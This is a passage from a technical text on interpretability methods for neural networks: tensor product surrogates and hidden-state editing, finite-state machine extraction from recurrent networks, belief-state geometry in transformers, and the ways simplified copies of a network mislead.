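McCoy and colleagues compared six role schemes on three kinds of network. The one-directional network reads and writes from left to right. The bidirectional network combines two half-sized networks that run in opposite directions, and the tree-based network merges neighbouring digits step by step, in an order that depends on their values. The last three columns give substitution accuracy, averaged over five training runs.

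| Role scheme | Roles of 5, 2 and 4 | One-directional | Bidirectional | Tree-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 1st; 2nd; 3rd | 0.871 | 0.097 | 0.041 |
| Right-to-left | 3rd from last; 2nd from last; last | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.069 |
| Bidirectional | both positions at once | 0.992 | 0.179 | 0.076 |
| Wickelroles | the neighbours: start and 2; 5 and 4; 2 and end | 0.279 | 0.166 | 0.095 |
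| Tree position | left; right-left; right-right | 0.246 | 0.128 | 0.958 |
| Bag of words | the same role for all | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.009 |

They had predicted that each network's roles would mirror its design, but this was true only of the tree-based network. Bidirectional roles fit the one-directional network best. These roles include the left-to-right position, so they should always fit at least as well as left-to-right roles. But the increase from 0.871 with left-to-right roles to 0.992 with bidirectional roles means that an item's distance from the end also affects how the network stores it. More roles don't guarantee a better fit, since the 21 bidirectional roles fit this network better than the 121 possible Wickelroles for digits.

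No scheme approximates the bidirectional network well. That network repeated only 83% of sequences correctly, so perhaps it never learned a reliable way to store order. This can't be the whole explanation, because a network with a one-directional encoder and a bidirectional decoder got 95% right, and the best scheme for it still reached only 0.40. Such networks may use roles that nobody has tried, or something other than a tensor product representation, but researchers can't tell which from a low score.

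Mixing encoders and decoders also showed that the decoder influences the roles more than the encoder does. When a one-directional encoder was trained with a tree-based decoder, tree roles scored 0.881 and left-to-right roles 0.053. The roles also depend on the task. For a one-directional network that reverses its input, right-to-left roles scored 0.986 and left-to-right roles 0.062. For one that sorts digits into ascending order, where the original order is irrelevant, a bag of words scored 0.892 and the best scheme 0.923. One would expect these results if the hidden state holds what the decoder needs, so they make it more credible that the method is detecting something real.

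### Encoders for English sentences

The results were much weaker for four existing networks that encode English sentences. These networks had no decoder that repeats the sentence, so McCoy and colleagues trained classifiers on the encodings and counted how often a classifier gave the same answer when given the surrogate's encoding instead. On average over three tasks (judging sentiment, paraphrase and similarity of meaning), a bag of words did about as well as any ordered scheme. For the encoder SPINN, the bag of words preserved 74% of the answers, and the ordered schemes preserved 73% to 76%.

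A fourth task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. On this task, tree roles preserved 76% of SPINN's answers, while a bag of words preserved only 58%. No scheme preserved more than 37% of the answers for the encoder Skip-thought, which is little better than guessing among three labels.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the encoders ignore word order, because a surrogate without order can pass any test that doesn't require it. McCoy and colleagues also tried equations between sentences, such as

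"I see now" − "I see" = "you know now" − "you know"

With left-to-right roles, both sides reduce to "now" in third place, so they are equal. With right-to-left roles, "see" is the last word of one sentence and the second-to-last word of the other, so the terms don't cancel. In all four encoders, the equations that should hold for a bag of words were the least accurate. So the encoders store some word order, but the classifiers mostly had little need for it.

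### Learning the roles

A researcher who has to guess the role scheme may never find the right one. Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, introduced ROLE, which learns the scheme instead. It has a dictionary of 50 role vectors with no assigned meaning. A small recurrent network reads the input and gives each word 50 weights that add up to 1, and the word's role vector is the weighted average of the dictionary. Training fits the weights along with everything else in the formula. A penalty favours giving each word a single role and using each role at most once per sequence.

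One test of encoder replacement used SCAN, a task of translating commands into actions. For example, "jump opposite left" becomes turn left, turn left, jump. The network, with a hidden state of 100 numbers, translated 98.47% of test commands correctly. ROLE reached a substitution accuracy of 94.83%. Wickelroles did best among the hand-made schemes, with 44.00%, and none of the others passed 11%.

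ROLE uses one recurrent network to explain another, and its blends of roles might carry information about the whole command. Soulos and colleagues therefore also tested it without blends. Giving each word only its highest-weighted role lowered the accuracy to 81.71%, but refitting the formula with those single roles raised it to 92.44%. ROLE used only 16 of the 50 roles. Soulos and colleagues then wrote 47 rules by hand to predict the roles, and these matched ROLE's choices exactly on 98.7% of commands.

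Some of the rules make obvious sense. Role 30 occurs only with the word "and", and role 17 only in commands that contain "after", which reverses the order of the two actions. In a command with "after", the last word before it has role 8 and the last word of the command has role 46, which are the positions where "twice" or "thrice" would be. Other rules look arbitrary, and a person would not have thought of the scheme as a whole.

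### Editing one item in the hidden state

If a hidden state is a sum of products, it should be possible to replace one item by subtraction and addition. To turn 5, 2, 4 into 5, 5, 4 in the example above, subtract the product for "2, second" and add the product for "5, second":

[1 3; 3 2] − [0 3; 0 1] + [0 1; 0 2] = [1 1; 3 3]

This is exactly the table for 5, 5, 4. Soulos and colleagues made such edits to the SCAN network's own hidden states, which they called constituent surgery. In one example, the input was "run left twice after jump opposite right thrice". They subtracted "run" in role 11 and added "look" in role 11, and the decoder's output changed from running to looking. Four more edits changed "jump" to "walk", "left" to "right", "twice" to "thrice" and "opposite" to "around". The output was correct after every edit. Over the whole experiment, they report high accuracy even for long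 series of edits, with a standard deviation below 1% across three training runs.

This test is not fully independent of the substitution test. If the formula fits well, subtracting the old product and adding the new one gives nearly the same hidden state as the formula would give for the new command, and the decoder has already handled states like that. But the edit starts from the network's real hidden state, so it keeps whatever the formula doesn't capture. If that part held a second copy of the word "run" that the decoder relied on, the edit would fail.

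### Transformers and language models

Applying the method to a transformer is harder because a transformer has a separate hidden state for every token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) in every layer. In an early attempt in 2019, Ganesh Jawahar and colleagues used only one of these states, the one at a special marker in the language model BERT. According to Soulos and colleagues, tree positions fitted this state better than the other hand-made schemes did.

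In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) extended the method, now named DISCOVER, to seven large language models. They first took a model's hidden state at the full stop ending a sentence, where the model has already processed all the words, and trained a new decoder to reconstruct the sentence from that state alone. They then gave the decoder states calculated from the formula. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the decoder reconstructed 71% of complex sentences from the real states and 96% from the calculated ones.

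The researchers interpret this as a sign that the model holds a noisy version of a symbolic structure, which the formula reproduces without the noise. That is plausible, but it also means that the surrogate is more accurate than it is faithful to the model. And the experiment can't show whether GPT-OSS itself uses the structure, because the decoder was new.

Their main experiment avoids this problem by having GPT-OSS generate the output. The six tasks were arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the result of short Python programs, and three ways of rewriting English sentences. For each task, they replaced the hidden states of the input in all 25 layers with states from the formula, and kept the model's own states only for the instructions and other fixed text. In the best role scheme, they assumed that each token's state stores that token and all earlier ones, with task-specific roles such as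 "adjective describing the object". Accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of the original model's on every task.

GPT-OSS also gave the intended new answer after most edits, averaging 90.3% across 31 types of edit. For example, in the problem −2 + 3 × −4, changing the stored 3 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type succeeded 97.8% of the time. Moving an adjective from the object of a sentence to its subject succeeded 98.0% of the time. Edits that changed an item usually worked almost as well when restricted to the states of that item's token. Edits that moved an item to a new role worked much less well under this restriction, which suggests that information about structure is spread over many tokens.

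The formula could still fit by memorising an unrelated vector for each pair of item and role, such as "C in third place". McCoy and colleagues tested for this by leaving certain pairs out when they fitted the formula. If a test sequence has three left-out pairs, a surrogate that had only memorised pairs could place the other items but would have to guess among six arrangements of the remaining three. For nearly all the networks, the surrogate did much better than guessing. The exceptions were GPT-OSS on arithmetic and a small transformer trained to interleave letters from the two ends of a list. For the others, this is good evidence that items and roles are separate components of the hidden state.

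The same algebra can also be used to read information out of a network. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, studied a transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello, with the 64 squares as roles and the contents of a square (own piece, opponent's piece or empty) as fillers. Their probe read the board from the hidden state with 99% accuracy. It matched the accuracy of 192 separate linear readouts, one for each combination of square and contents, while using 57.5% as many parameters. Edits based on either the probe or the separate readouts changed the model's predicted moves almost without error, so the case for shared structure rests more on the smaller number of parameters and the geometry of the fitted vectors than on the edits.

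### How the network builds the sum

When the formula fits well and the edits work, a researcher has learned which items the hidden state holds, roughly which positions it distinguishes, and how the two combine. However, the roles only set an upper limit on how finely the network distinguishes positions. Bidirectional roles would perfectly fit a network that stores only left-to-right positions, because the fitting could give the same vector to every role with the same left-to-right position. To find out which positions the network distinguishes, a researcher would have to keep simplifying the role scheme until the accuracy fell.

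A good fit also doesn't show how the network combines an item with its role. On the reversal network, McCoy and colleagues also tried multiplying the two vectors element by element. With 60-number vectors, this gave a substitution accuracy of 0.993 for bidirectional roles, about the same as the full tensor product. The element-by-element products are the diagonal of the full table, so M can reproduce the simpler scheme by giving all the other cells zero weight. Several other proposals for storing symbols in vectors are also special cases of the tensor product with a suitable M, so a good fit is compatible with any of them.

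In Marr's terms, the formula describes the representation and leaves out most of the algorithm. It takes in the whole sequence at once, whereas a recurrent encoder has to build its hidden state item by item. If the encoder uses right-to-left roles, each new item changes the role of every item already stored. After it reads 5 and 2, the 5 is second from last, and once it reads the 4, the 5 is third from last. The encoder could make this change by multiplying its whole hidden state by one fixed matrix that turns each role vector into the next, or it could have separate machinery for each position. Both methods would produce the same hidden state and the same substitution accuracy.

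For GPT-OSS, the missing part includes the arithmetic. The formula adds up one contribution per item, so no term depends on the values of two numbers at once. It can store 3 and −4 but can't multiply them. The parts of the model that McCoy and colleagues left in place must do the multiplication, by steps the formula doesn't describe. Soulos and colleagues likewise wrote that it was still unknown how a network's weights turn the input into a tensor product representation. They proposed comparing the hidden states after "jump right" and "jump right twice" to work out what the extra word had changed.

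## Extracting finite-state machines from hidden states

A tensor product formula gives a network's hidden state after a whole sequence but doesn't describe how the network updates that state after each item. For some networks, a finite automaton (or finite-state machine) can describe these updates. This surrogate has a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them.

An automaton has a set of states, one of which is the starting state, and a set of possible input symbols. A transition rule gives the next state for every combination of state and symbol, and each state has an output. The usual example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even or an odd number of ones. Two states are enough:

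| State | Output | Next state after a 0 | Next state after a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even (start) | 0 | Even | Odd |
| Odd | 1 | Odd | Even |

On the string 1, 0, 1, 1, the machine moves to Odd, stays there, moves to Even and ends in Odd, so it outputs 1. It works on strings of any length without counting the ones.

A recurrent network has almost the same form:

hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ) and yₜ = Y(hₜ)

Here F combines the previous hidden state with the new symbol, and Y turns the hidden state into an output. Unlike the state of a finite-state machine, h is a list of real numbers and can take a practically unlimited number of values. To extract an automaton, a researcher has to decide which hidden states count as the same state.

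### Clusters and counterexamples

In the older procedure, the researcher runs the network on many sequences, records every hidden state, groups the states by position, and counts how often each symbol takes the network from one group to another. Suppose the network reads a 1 in group A 100 times and lands in group B 98 times. The researcher draws an arrow from A to B, and the two exceptions suggest that the grouping is imperfect. If the process being modelled is random, the researcher uses the counts to estimate the transition probabilities.

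In 1996, Omlin and Giles formed the groups with a grid that cut the range of every unit into equal intervals. With 50 units and only two intervals each, the grid has 2⁵⁰ cells, or about a quadrillion. A common alternative is k-means, which places k centres among the hidden states and assigns each state to the nearest one. The researcher chooses k. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav pointed out in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017) that both methods fix the groups before the exploration starts. If a group mixes hidden states that behave differently, neither method can detect this.

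Their own procedure builds on L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987 that learns an automaton from two kinds of query. A membership query asks for the label of one string. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton is right. If it is wrong, the reply must include a counterexample, a string the automaton labels incorrectly.

For parity, L* first queries the empty string, 0 and 1, whose labels are even, even and odd. Because 1 and the empty string have different labels, L* creates a second state for 1 and queries 10 and 11, which are odd and even. These five labels determine the two-state machine in the table, which L* submits for an equivalence query.

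Membership queries are easy, because the researcher can run the network. Equivalence queries are probably intractable, so Weiss and colleagues approximate them using the hidden states. They start with every hidden state in a single group and explore the network's transitions between groups alongside the proposed automaton's transitions. When the grouping and the automaton disagree about a string, the researchers run the network on that string. If the automaton is wrong, the string is a counterexample. If the grouping is wrong, they split one group in two and restart the comparison. Every counterexample is a real disagreement between the automaton and the network, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the two are equivalent.

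The method worked well on networks that had learned simple rules. Weiss and colleagues used it to recover all seven Tomita languages, a standard set defined by rules such as "no three zeros in a row", in under two seconds each. On networks trained to imitate random ten-state automata, most of the extracted machines had 10 or 11 states and agreed with the network on at least 99.8% of test strings. On the same networks, the grid method often produced more than 60,000 states and had not finished after 1,000 seconds.

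The counterexamples were useful even when the extraction failed. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, had 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but the procedure soon found that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. After 178 seconds, L* produced an automaton with 134 states whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. Weiss and colleagues suspected that no small automaton could represent what this network had learned.

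Even a successful extraction by L* reveals little about the network's internal steps. L* always proposes the smallest automaton that fits the labels it has received, and those labels are all outputs of the network. The hidden states only help in the search for counterexamples, so a parity network with 40 hidden states for "even" would give the same two-state machine as a network with one. A researcher still has to group the hidden states to find out which states the network distinguishes.

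### From a memorised tree to a finite machine

van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, did this at every stage of training. Their network had one recurrent layer of 100 units and trained on the parity of all strings of up to ten symbols. They treated two hidden states as the same if the distance between them was below a small cutoff, 1% of the standard deviation of all the hidden states. The transitions then followed from running the network one symbol further.

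At the start of training, the random weights were small, so the hidden states were close together and the automaton had only a few states with arbitrary outputs. It then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for every training string. This tree had memorised the data and could not process strings of 11 symbols, because its last layer of states had no outgoing transitions. When the training loss reached zero, states began to merge. At some point every transition led to an existing state, and the automaton was finite.

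When the states merged, the error on long strings fell suddenly at all lengths. The network was then accurate on strings of up to 10,000 symbols, a thousand times longer than any it had trained on. This would be expected if the network had become a finite-state machine, because a long string would then only revisit states that short strings had already reached. Testing on long strings was still necessary because hidden states within the cutoff differ slightly, and those differences could have grown over thousands of steps.

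The loss doesn't reward merging hidden states, so it is less obvious why training would merge them. Van Rossem and Saxe explain it using continuity. Suppose two strings should have the same output, but the network is right about only the first. Moving the second string's hidden state towards the first's also moves its output towards the correct answer, so merging can be the fastest way to reduce the loss.

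They turned this into a formula by treating the two hidden states as freely adjustable points and approximating the outputs as linear near them. Let D be the distance between the hidden states at the end of training. Then

D² = A/2 + √(A²/4 + B²)

with

A = D₀² − r · E₀²/D₀² and B² = r · T²

D₀ is the initial distance between the hidden states, E₀² is the average squared difference between the network's initial predictions for the two strings, and T² is the average squared difference between their targets. Both averages are over the N continuations in the training data that can follow both strings. r is N times the ratio of the hidden states' effective learning rate to that of the outputs.

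The two states merge only if D is zero, which requires B = 0 and A < 0. If A = −3 and B = 0, for example, D² = −1.5 + 1.5 = 0. If A = −3 and B = 2, then D² = −1.5 + 2.5 = 1, so the states remain apart. This means that a pair of strings can't merge if their targets differ after even one shared continuation. For pairs whose targets always agree, the condition A < 0 roughly becomes

C < N · G^(n−m)

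where m is the length of the shorter string, n is the length of the shortest continuation, and C is an unknown constant that depends on the network's design. G is the average factor by which one recurrent step shrinks distances at the start of training, and is less than 1. With G = 1/2, each additional symbol in the shorter string doubles the right-hand side if N stays the same. Merging is therefore easier for long strings, with small initial weights, and with plenty of data.

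In the experiment, 103,460 pairs of hidden states merged, and all of them had the same future outputs. This shows the mergers were harmless, but it is weak evidence for the theory, because strings with nearly the same hidden state will have nearly the same outputs from then on. Any network that is accurate on the training data would therefore have to keep apart pairs whose future outputs differ.

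The predictions about length, weights and data are better tests, and the results matched them. Mergers occurred only when the shorter string exceeded a certain length. When van Rossem and Saxe varied the initial weights and the amount of training data, accuracy on strings of 100 symbols jumped from 50% to 100% across a sharp boundary, although all the networks had fitted their training data. The results were similar with a different activation function and on random tasks defined by automata of up to seven states. The average distance between hidden states rose throughout training, so the merging was not just a general shrinking of the hidden states.

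Many pairs of states that could have merged never did, so the final automaton had far more than two states. Hopcroft's algorithm, a standard procedure for merging all states that no continuation of the input can distinguish, reduced it to the two-state parity machine. The two-state machine is therefore a correct but coarse description of the network. Each extracted state belongs to either Even or Odd, and states in the same group move to the same group when they read the same symbol, but the network has several hidden states for each group.

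The theory applies less well to transformers, which have no recurrent step to carry one state into the next. In a one-layer transformer trained on subtraction modulo 96, van Rossem and Saxe found no clear merging of hidden states, though the attention patterns first diverged and then merged.

### Very large alphabets

An ordinary automaton needs a transition for every symbol in every state, which is impossible if the inputs are real numbers. In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) labelled the transitions with intervals instead. One transition might cover all numbers from 0 to 10 and another all negative numbers down to −10.

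Their method builds a tree from recorded runs of the network, then merges states whose hidden states point in similar directions, but never an accepting state with a rejecting one. They tested it on the seven Tomita languages and on versions that replaced the two symbols with numbers from the two intervals. In their corrected results, the automata had one to four states and matched the networks on every test string in both sets.

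This was a fairly easy test, because the researchers chose the intervals in advance and the rules depended only on which interval a number was in. With an unfamiliar network, nobody would know where to draw the boundaries. The method can sometimes detect that a division is too coarse, because two runs will pass through the same intervals and end with different outputs. Slimi and colleagues also note that the merged automaton may accept strings that the network rejects.

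### Transformers trained on hidden Markov models

The networks described so far all learned deterministic rules. Predicting a random process is harder to describe with an automaton. Hidden Markov models make good test cases because the researcher knows the correct answer. A hidden Markov model is a Markov chain, like those in Park and colleagues' experiments, except that its states are hidden and each one emits visible symbols with its own probabilities. A network trained to predict the next symbol receives only the symbols, not the states.

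*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) used such processes to test whether clustering recovers the right transitions from a transformer. The benchmark has four hidden states and six symbols. The transition probabilities are the same in every condition, but the state is easier to infer from the symbols in some conditions than in others. In the easy condition, three of the four states each emit one particular symbol at least 72% of the time. In the hard condition, no state emits any symbol more than 25% of the time.

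The experiment used 15 small two-layer transformers, five for each condition. X divided their hidden states into four clusters with k-means, matched each cluster to one of the true states, and estimated the probability of moving from cluster i to cluster j as

(number of moves from i to j) / (number of visits to i)

The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and estimated probabilities, averaged over the four states, so a perfect match scores 0. For comparison, estimating the odds of a fair coin as 73 to 27 gives a divergence of about 0.12.

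| Condition | Trained transformer | Untrained transformer | Shuffled cluster labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 | 0.359 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 | 0.359 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.359 |

In the easy condition, the trained transformer did well, but one with random weights did about as well, so the recovered transitions are not evidence of anything learned. The likely reason is that each symbol nearly determines the state. Random weights still produce different hidden states for different recent symbols, and k-means can separate them. In the medium condition, training improved the score in all five pairs of networks, by 0.049 on average.

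X also replaced one hidden state in the trained transformers with another from a different sequence. In the easy condition, the output diverged by 0.009 if the replacement came from the same cluster and by 0.236 if it came from a different one. The corresponding figures were 0.007 and 0.080 in the medium condition, and 0.001 and 0.003 in the hard one. So the clusters matter for the output in the easy and medium conditions, even though training did not make the transitions easier to recover in the easy condition.

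The hard condition is difficult to interpret because the transformers may have learned little more than the overall frequency of each symbol, in which case there were hardly any states to find. They stopped training once their prediction loss was within 0.02 nats (a unit of information) of the best possible, and their average shortfall was 0.0190 nats. But the published probabilities imply that even seeing the hidden state would improve predictions by only about 0.0185 nats over knowing just the symbol frequencies.

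The benchmark also makes the task easier for the method, because k-means was given the true number of states and the true labels were used to match the clusters. A second set of transition probabilities gave the same pattern of easy, medium and hard cases, but all the networks were very small.

### Beliefs instead of states

Clustering can fail on such a process for a more basic reason. A good predictor usually can't determine the hidden state, so it has to track the probability of each state. This list of probabilities is called a belief state.

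Consider a process that produces 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Its three hidden states, Zero, One and Random, are named after what comes next. An observer who joins at an unknown point gives each state a probability of 1/3. If the first symbol is a 1, the process was either in One, which always emits a 1, or in Random, which does so half the time. One is twice as likely, and the process has since moved on one state, so the new belief is 2/3 for Random and 1/3 for Zero. If the next symbol is also a 1, the process must have been in Random, so the observer is now certain that it is in Zero.

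The general rule, which is Bayes' theorem applied one symbol at a time, is

b′ = b T⁽ˣ⁾ / (b T⁽ˣ⁾ 1)

Here b is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities. The entry of T⁽ˣ⁾ in row i and column j is the probability that the process, when in state i, emits symbol x and moves to state j. Multiplying the numerator by 1, a column of ones, adds up its entries, and dividing by that total makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

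If a process produces only finitely many beliefs, a finite automaton can track them exactly. Some processes produce infinitely many, so no finite automaton can reproduce them all. One example is Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols. Each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state, and together the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

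In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked for this pattern in a transformer trained on Mess3. They used linear regression to predict the correct belief from the 64 numbers in each of the transformer's final hidden states. The predicted points reproduced the fractal. It was still visible when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, but it disappeared when they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs.

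A second process, called RRXOR, produces 36 distinct beliefs, many of which lead to the same prediction for the next symbol. Although the transformer was trained only to predict the next symbol, distances between its hidden states closely followed the distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95), and followed the differences between next-symbol predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). This result required combining the hidden states of all layers, because no single layer contained the full pattern.

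Random weights are a concern here too. In the Markovian Circuit Tracing experiments, Abdullah X could decode beliefs from untrained transformers about as well as from trained ones, and a record of the last four symbols worked at least as well as either. For Mess3, however, Shai and colleagues found that the fractal emerged gradually during training. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, tracked 16 transformers through ten million steps of training on Mess3 and found that the decoding error fell steadily along with the prediction error. In one transformer trained for 100 million steps, though, the decoding error eventually rose again and began to level off. Its hidden states may have been converging to something close, but not identical, to the correct beliefs.

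Shai and colleagues didn't test how a transformer updates its beliefs. The formula above works through the symbols in order, but a transformer's attention layer processes them all at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) works out what a one-layer transformer does instead on Mess3. The attention layer starts from the average belief and adds a separate correction for each earlier symbol, regardless of the symbols around it. The corrections shrink with distance, by a factor of 0.55 per step in one example. This produces a different fractal from the correct one, which the layer after attention then moves close to the correct beliefs. A researcher who looked only at the final hidden states would wrongly conclude that the transformer updates its beliefs one symbol at a time.

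### When a finite machine is a fair summary

A finite machine can still approximate a system with infinitely many states well. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) explains that contexts with nearby beliefs must lead to similar predictions. Putting nearby beliefs in one cluster therefore loses little accuracy, as long as the errors don't build up. One check is whether the previous cluster helps to predict the next one, and whether the cluster before that adds much more. In the easy condition of Markovian Circuit Tracing, the previous cluster reduced the prediction loss by 0.104 nats and the one before it by a further 0.011. A machine that remembers only its current state was thus a reasonable, though imperfect, summary.

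Sometimes an exact finite machine exists but is too large to be useful. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on a hidden Markov model with three symbols. The attention layer collected the most recent symbols, and a fixed linear map turned them into a prediction. The transformer's output weights nearly matched those of the best linear predictor that uses only the last eight symbols. Any such predictor is equivalent to an automaton with one state for each possible window, but that automaton would have 3⁸ = 6,561 states, so "a weighted sum of the last eight symbols" is a better explanation.

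Nested structures have the same problem. To check brackets of two kinds, such as ( and [, an automaton needs a separate state for each possible sequence of open brackets. If the nesting is at most ten deep, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,047 such sequences. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) shows that for a broader class of nested grammars, the number of states grows exponentially with depth, whereas a deep transformer can process the nesting one level at a time.

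A network can imitate a process without having one cluster of hidden states for each state of the process. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained recurrent networks to turn random noise into sequences with the same statistics as a hidden Markov model. Without noise, the hidden state of each network settled at a single point. With noise, it moved around a loop, lingering in a few slow regions that corresponded to different outputs and passing quickly between them. When the researchers lengthened a chain of hidden Markov states from two to five, the networks didn't add slow regions. Instead, the networks produced the intermediate output probabilities by changing how the outputs depended on the position along the loop. The five-state model describes the statistics of such a network's output well, but clustering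 the network's hidden states by where they linger would not recover five states.

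## Simplified copies of a network and where they fail

Researchers build surrogates such as trees, tensor product formulas and automata separately from the network. They can also make a surrogate by copying the network and simplifying one part of the copy. People often make assumptions about how such a copy would behave without building it. For example, someone who plots 32-dimensional hidden states in two dimensions and infers an algorithm from the plot is assuming that a network with only those two dimensions would behave in much the same way.

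Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, built simplified copies of transformers and ran them on inputs unlike those in training. They simplified attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions. Each position has a query and a key, both lists of numbers. To score an earlier position, the attention layer multiplies the current query by that position's key, number by number, and adds up the results. It then gives each position a weight proportional to e^score, with the weights adding up to 1, and passes on the weighted average of the information at those positions.

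They made three kinds of copy:

- A low-rank copy keeps only the main directions of the keys and queries. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, ranks the directions by how much of the variation they account for, and the copy discards all but the first few.
- A clustered copy replaces every key and query with the nearest of k cluster centres, much like the older way of extracting automata.
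- A single-item copy puts all of its attention on the highest-scoring position.

The directions and cluster centres came from 1,000 training sequences. The single-item copy needs no data.

### Nested brackets

The main task was to predict the next symbol in sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and nesting up to ten deep. The transformers had two layers and 32-dimensional hidden states, and they trained on 200,000 sequences.

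Researchers already knew one way for a two-layer transformer to predict the type of the next closing bracket. The first layer computes the nesting depth at each position by subtracting the number of closing brackets so far from the number of opening ones. The second layer finds the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. After "( [ ]", for example, the depths are 1, 2 and 1. The most recent opening bracket at depth 1 is "(", so the next closing bracket must be ")".

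In charts of its hidden states, the trained network seemed to work much like the hand-written algorithm. In the second layer, the direction of a key or query encoded depth and its length encoded position. The match wasn't perfect, because the first layer also passed on each bracket's type and position, which that algorithm doesn't need at that stage.

Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second attention layer and compared the copies with the network on several test sets. The structure of a sequence is its pattern of opening and closing brackets, regardless of type, so "([])[]" and "{()}()" have the same structure. The accuracy figures are for closing brackets at least ten positions after their matching opening brackets.

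| Test sequences | Accuracy of the original | Low-rank and clustered copies | Single-item copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structures from training, with different bracket types | Perfect | Close to the original | Close to the original |
| New structures | Nearly perfect | Less faithful | Close to the original |
| Deeper nesting | About 75% | Less faithful | Slightly more accurate than the original |

On familiar structures, a low-rank copy with only four of the 32 dimensions made the same prediction as the network nearly 100% of the time. On new structures, the copy often made different predictions, although the network was still almost always right. A researcher who tested the copy only on familiar structures would conclude that four dimensions were enough, and would then wrongly predict that the network would fail on new ones.

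Length can't be the whole explanation for the gap. The familiar sequences were much shorter, with at most 30 brackets, which could have made them easier to imitate, but the gap also appeared on new structures of no more than 32 brackets.

The single-item copy had the opposite problem. It was faithful to the network on new structures but did slightly better than the network at greater depths. At those depths, the network often gave the correct bracket the largest weight but also gave some weight to others. If the correct bracket has 40% of the weight and several wrong ones share the other 60%, the average may point to a wrong answer, whereas the copy uses only the correct bracket. Someone who studied only the copy would therefore overestimate how well the network handles deep nesting.

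### Why most of the variance is not the whole computation

The copies' mistakes show what the simplification removed. One of the main directions of the keys and queries encoded whether the depth was odd or even. This is useful because an even number of symbols always separates a bracket from its partner, so the network can ignore half of the positions. The simplified copies kept this distinction but blurred the finer ones. On new structures, they tended to attend to a position an even number of places away from the correct one.

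A small example shows how this can happen even when a copy keeps almost all of the variance. Suppose that each key is a pair of numbers that depends only on depth:

| Depth | Full key | Key in the low-rank copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 1) | (10, 0) |
| 2 | (−10, 1) | (−10, 0) |
| 3 | (10, −1) | (10, 0) |
| 4 | (−10, −1) | (−10, 0) |

If the four depths are equally common, the first number has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1. A copy that keeps only the first number therefore retains 100/101 of the total variance, or about 99%.

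Suppose the query at depth 2 is (−10, 1), and the sequence contains one opening bracket at each depth. The score is 101 for the bracket at depth 2 and 99 for the one at depth 4. The scores at odd depths are about −100, so their weights are negligible. Because the top two scores differ by 2, the weight on the bracket at depth 2 is e², or about 7.4, times the weight on the one at depth 4. The network gives the correct bracket 88% of its attention and the one at depth 4 12%. In the copy, both scores are 100, so each of these two brackets gets half the attention.

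So the direction with 1% of the variance determines which bracket the network finds. If the test sequences never went deeper than 2, nobody would notice it was missing, because depth 2 would be the only even depth.

Variance measures how widely the hidden states spread out in a direction, averaged over a chosen set of inputs. A direction's importance to the computation depends on how later steps use it, so a direction with little variance can matter a lot if those steps amplify small differences. Features that are common or easy to compute also tend to take up more of the variance. Some of the variance can matter little to the computation, as when Zhang and McCoy's decoders barely used the variance that the tensor product formula missed.

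Friedman and colleagues thought that including deeper sequences when calculating the main directions might reduce the gap in some cases. Their charts suggest that the network may use additional directions for depths beyond ten, which a calculation based on shallower sequences would discard. But more varied data wouldn't preserve a feature that is weak on every input, as in the example above. The researcher would also need to know in advance which unfamiliar inputs will matter.

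Clustering can also remove information that the algorithm needs. With 16 clusters, most groups of queries corresponded roughly to a depth, which made the depth-matching algorithm easy to see. But the algorithm also has to find the most recent opening bracket at that depth. If two opening brackets have keys in the same cluster, the copy gives them identical scores, when the later one should score higher.

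### Predicting computer code

In a second, more realistic experiment, Friedman and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next character in about 200,000 Java functions. The transformers had four layers, each with four attention heads (attention calculations that run in parallel). The researchers then made low-rank copies, simplifying one head at a time. The copies agreed with the original networks more often on new Java functions than on functions in JavaScript, PHP or Go, even when the researchers counted only characters that the original network had predicted correctly.

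There was no clear gap between the original network and its simplified copy on Java functions with deeper nesting than in training. In code written by people, the surrounding text often makes the next bracket predictable, so a copy with less precise attention can still get it right.

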